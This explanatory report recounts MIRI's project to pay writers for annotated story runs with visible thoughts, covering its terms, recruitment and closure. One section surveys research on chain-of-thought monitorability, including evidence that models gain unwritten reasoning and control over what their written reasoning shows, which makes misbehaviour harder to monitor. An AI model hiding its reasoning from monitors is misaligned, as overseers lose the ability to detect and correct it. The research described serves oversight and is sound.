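The researchers could not independently observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could rule out particular ways for the text to be unfaithful but could not certify that it was faithful. An edited sentence may also clash with the surrounding text, and the model may react to that mismatch instead of the content.

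*LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, therefore includes a check based on cutting the reasoning short, which it adapts from Lanham and colleagues. For a question q, an answer a and reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives its answer a 90 percent probability after all its reasoning and 30 percent without step i and everything after it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives 90 percent both times, the score is zero and those steps added nothing. MIRI could have applied the same measure by comparing the probability of each prompt with and without the thoughts before it. The score would then be how much the thoughts reduce the loss on the prompt, so the training plan already contained most of what this test needs.

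### Readable reasoning at the end of 2026

By 2025, developers were relying on models' written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect one that misses some misbehaviour. They warned that the opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The group came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, and included Evan Hubinger, whose survey of alignment proposals Soares had cited in 2021.

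OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to think they were right. OpenAI studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how far they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity on general text falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so it is the same kind of penalty that MIRI meant to minimise. Developers lower it whenever they build a better base model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

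draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link with perplexity. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models show many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable weakening, some of them faster than the institute had anticipated.

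Further training may restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, as measured by mutual information. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three.

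This is close to what MIRI wanted, and it requires no human-written thoughts. MIRI's data would have rewarded a model for using whatever information the authors happened to put in the thoughts, while this method rewards the model for putting the information there itself. But mutual information is symmetric, and two texts with a common cause can share a lot of it even if neither affects the other. A high score therefore does not replace the editing test.

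## Payments, writers and the shutdown

MIRI's training plan depended on people writing the DM's thoughts by hand, and the $1.2 million was meant to pay for that writing.

### The original terms

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten completed runs it accepted. Another $1 million would go to whoever showed they could scale up their process to produce 100 more. Eliezer Yudkowsky or his delegates would decide, at their sole discretion, whether a run was good enough. An author could therefore write 600 pages and earn nothing, and MIRI strongly recommended checking with its staff before putting in much time.

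MIRI was also willing to pay expenses and small salaries in advance and deduct them from any prize. A group that had received $15,000 up front, for example, would get only $5,000 more when MIRI accepted its run. Since the deduction applied only to prizes, MIRI apparently meant to bear the loss if a group it had funded didn't win one.

To get this support, applicants had to explain the idea of an annotated run in their own words, write four steps (two they thought were good, one borderline and one bad), and comment on what they had written. MIRI did not pay for this work, but promising applicants would get a 20-minute video call with senior research staff. MIRI could also offer a few desks in Berkeley and weekly check-ins.

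MIRI expected the winner of the $1 million to spend some of it on producing the 100 runs and keep the rest. It was willing to pay before all 100 existed, once it was convinced that the process would scale. It might split the money if several groups reached that point at about the same time. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) repeated both offers a month later.

The table converts these terms and MIRI's later contract rate, using MIRI's estimate that a run has 1,000 steps and 300,000 words and takes two author-months.

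| Offer | Per step | Per word | Per author-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten runs, $20,000 each | $20 | 6.7 cents | $10,000 |
| 100 further runs, $1 million in all | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000 |
| Later contracts | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000 |

The $10 a step for the 100 further runs had to cover the organiser as well as the writers. An organiser who paid writers $7 a step would have spent $700,000 and kept $300,000. The monthly figures also depend on a fast pace of about three steps an hour. At that pace, $20 a step comes to $60 an hour, but an author who wrote one step an hour would have earned $20 an hour.

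### Who came forward

Many of the people who replied on LessWrong wanted to write, but MIRI was hoping above all to find executives. One volunteer offered to play either the DM or the player, though not both, and said that a dollar a step would be enough because the work sounded fun. This person did not feel able to run the operation because they lacked management experience and time. Another offered to write in either role but expected to be ineffective as the head of a project "for similar reasons".

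Other commenters were more interested in organising. One thought that three or four dedicated writers could produce a run quickly and share the $20,000, and claimed they could find another 10 to 20 people to work part time through role-playing communities and universities. MIRI had estimated that 100 runs would take 20 author-years, so even 20 people working half time would have needed two years.

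Another commenter set up a Discord server where writers and organisers could meet and work out how to share credit. The commenter wanted no money and was happy for someone else to run things and take a management fee. MIRI later directed its authors to the server to ask its staff and other writers questions.

Within days of the project's announcement, Stella Biderman, who had objected to the length of the runs, offered EleutherAI's help with the machine learning. EleutherAI would advise on the design or train the models, free of charge. MIRI therefore had a credible offer of help with the training and needed only the data.

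About a year after the announcement, a LessWrong user reported joining a friend to write a glowfic thread in the project's format. Glowfic is online fiction in which several people take turns posting parts of a story, usually as different characters, so its writers were already used to something like a run. The user was grateful for a chance to take part in an alignment project "more-or-less directly", but didn't say whether MIRI had accepted or paid for the thread.

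### The first accepted run

In its FAQ, MIRI promised to pay $20 a step for partial runs that met the quality bar, covering at least the first 5,000 steps it received. Authors no longer had to finish a run to be paid. Paying for 5,000 steps would cost $100,000, half of the money for the first ten runs.

Rob Bensinger announced the first success on 20 January 2022, in a comment on So8res's Effective Altruism Forum post. A team led by the LessWrong user Vanilla_cabs had submitted 266 steps and earned $5,320. The team was still expanding the run, and Bensinger expected the final version to be much longer and to earn more. With the team's permission, he published the partial run as an example for other authors. He added that Vanilla_cabs was open to paid consulting for anyone who wanted feedback from someone who had shown they could meet the standard.

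This showed that people outside MIRI could write what it wanted, but it was weaker evidence of whether they could do so at the speed MIRI had in mind. If the team began when MIRI announced the project, it averaged about five steps a day, and at that rate a full run would take more than six months. Nobody has said how many people were on the team, when they started or how many hours they worked, though, and they may have spent much of that time learning the format.

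### Complaints about pay and recruitment

One commenter thought the bounty was too low to attract skilled writers. The commenter said most publications paid 6 to 10 cents a word, while MIRI was offering about 3.3 cents for odd work that would not help a writer's career or satisfy an artistic ambition. The 3.3 cents is right for the $1 million batch, but the first ten runs paid twice as much, which was within the range the commenter gave. MIRI was also asking for less polish, and said elsewhere in the discussion that it did not want a 300,000-word edited novel.

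The objection better explains why the project would struggle to grow. The higher rate applied only to the first ten runs, and whoever took on the next 100 would have had to recruit far more writers at half that rate or less. The volunteer who asked for a dollar a step shows that some people would have done the work for other reasons, but a project of this size can't rely on finding enough of them.

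Another commenter found the contest off-putting because it seemed winner-take-all and likely to encourage people to look out for themselves, when the work was collaborative. The project replied that the $20,000 prizes need not all go to one group, and that it might ask more than one group to contribute to the larger dataset. It welcomed cooperation but did not want everyone to produce ten runs together and then disband, because the ten runs were meant to show who could go on to make a hundred. Someone else defended the contest, saying MIRI would find it easier to deal with one distributor than with a hundred authors.

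That defence makes sense only if a distributor comes forward. Until then, a contest like this discourages the loose cooperation that would at least have produced some data.

Readers also complained about the announcement's wording. One commenter thought that role-players could do a lot for the project but worried that most of them would not understand the announcement, which was full of ideas from AI research. The commenter suggested telling them, in plain English, that MIRI would pay dungeon masters for transcripts of their games with notes on their thinking. Another reader had never played such games and found the word "dungeon" confusing and slightly unpleasant. MIRI's later guide for authors solved most of these problems, since it explains what a dungeon master does and requires no knowledge of AI.

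Several people asked why MIRI didn't use a company whose business is collecting data from human workers, such as Surge, Scale or Samasource. One of them thought the dataset should be "pretty easy" to produce and was disappointed that so little had happened. Another wasn't convinced that annotated stories were especially useful, but thought learning to collect large amounts of good data on strange tasks would be very valuable for alignment.

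MIRI does not seem to have replied publicly to the suggestion. Its terms did not rule out such a company, and an applicant could presumably have hired one. A data company would already have had the recruiters, payment systems and reviewers that MIRI lacked, and MIRI ended up building a small operation of the same kind itself. But a data company might not have had many workers who could observe their own reasoning while inventing a story, and buying the data would have done little to help MIRI find someone to lead its other projects.

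### From prizes to piecework

Under its later scheme, MIRI offered writers $100 to read the guidelines carefully and submit a sample of 6 to 8 steps, with an outline of less than a page for the rest of the story. If its reviewers liked the sample, MIRI would pay $50 for 5 more steps and give detailed feedback on what to change. Writers who got through both rounds received a contract at $10 a step, paid every month or after every 100 steps.

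For the first sample in the trial, a newcomer earned $12.50 to $16.67 a step, more than the contract's $10, although that included reading the guidelines and writing the outline. The next five steps paid the contract rate. In 2021, MIRI had asked people applying for support to write four steps without pay.

Writers submitted their steps through a web application and had to let MIRI modify and reuse the work without crediting them. MIRI paid by the step, so a short step earned as much as a long one, which gave writers some reason to keep the thoughts short. Reviewers could send back thin work during the trial, and MIRI kept the final say over payment.

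The new scheme was open by early February 2023, when Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten advertised it in *Open Thread 262*. MIRI would pay $100 for good first attempts and "maybe hire you to produce more". The post mentions a Berkeley meetup "this Tuesday", which *Berkeley Meetup On Tuesday Special* dates to 7 February, so the thread ran in the days before that.

Five weeks later, on 14 March 2023, MIRI announced that the $20,000 prizes were no longer available and that it would pay $10 a step for all new runs. Writers whose runs it had approved for full production before January 2023 would keep their existing rate until they finished. This exception suggests that some runs from the prize period were still unfinished more than fifteen months after the offer. The notice did not mention the $1 million.

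At $10 a step, 100 runs would cost $1 million in writers' fees alone, as much as MIRI had once offered for the writing and the management together. MIRI also now had to manage the work itself, a job for which it had hoped to find an executive. According to the guide, its reviewers were "pretty busy dealing with submissions" and had little time for other questions. Still, paying by the step was a sensible way to get more text from people who wanted to write but not to manage anything.

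Without giving a reason, MIRI suspended recruitment of new writers on 12 October 2023 and said it would reject anything they submitted after that date.

### The closure

MIRI (2024) announced in its May newsletter that it was shutting the project down, and added a notice to the original announcement on 31 May 2024. The guide for authors dates the closure to 31 May 2023, which must be a slip. MIRI suspended recruitment in October 2023, which it would have had no reason to do if the project had already closed. In the newsletter, MIRI also thanked writers and support staff for their work over "the last two and a half years", which is the time from November 2021 to May 2024.

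MIRI explained in the newsletter that it had hoped for a dataset and an executive, but "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also advanced in the meantime. MIRI said that a dataset it would have found useful in 2022 might no longer be useful if it arrived more than two years later, especially as alignment researchers were working to a deadline.

The newsletter doesn't say which developments had made the data less useful. Chain-of-thought prompting is an obvious candidate, since it needed no such dataset. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out while the writers were working, and the newsletter says that some of MIRI's staff were more impressed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than they had expected to be.

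The delay was probably due to the lack of an executive. MIRI estimated that producing 100 runs by the end of 2022 would require someone to keep about 20 skilled writers working full time all year. No one who could do that came forward, and a few reviewers dealing with writers one at a time were unlikely to catch up.

MIRI's priorities had changed too, although it did not give this as a reason. In the same newsletter, MIRI reported that two writers had joined its communications team and that its new Technical Governance Team had sent comments on AI policy to the US government and the United Nations.

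### What MIRI never reported

In 2021, MIRI said it planned to report prize awards publicly. The only award with a public figure seems to be the $5,320 for the Vanilla_cabs run. There is no public count of the runs that writers finished or that MIRI accepted, and no public total of what MIRI paid writers. There is also no sign that MIRI released the collected data or that anyone trained a model on it.

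MIRI published no newsletter, the natural place for such reports, between July 2022 and April 2024, when most of the paid writing must have taken place. About a year into the project, the glowfic writer had asked for news of it. When MIRI resumed the newsletter, it thanked "many writers" without saying how many there were or what they had produced.

Nobody seems to have won the $1 million, since MIRI said that its hope of attracting an organiser had failed. The full dataset was probably never completed, because MIRI described it as becoming available only after a delay of two years or more. MIRI could still have trained a model privately on a smaller set of runs.

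The annotated examples that MIRI itself published are mainly the Vanilla_cabs run and the sample by Yudkowsky and his co-author. Together they total roughly 300 steps of the 110,000 MIRI had set out to buy.
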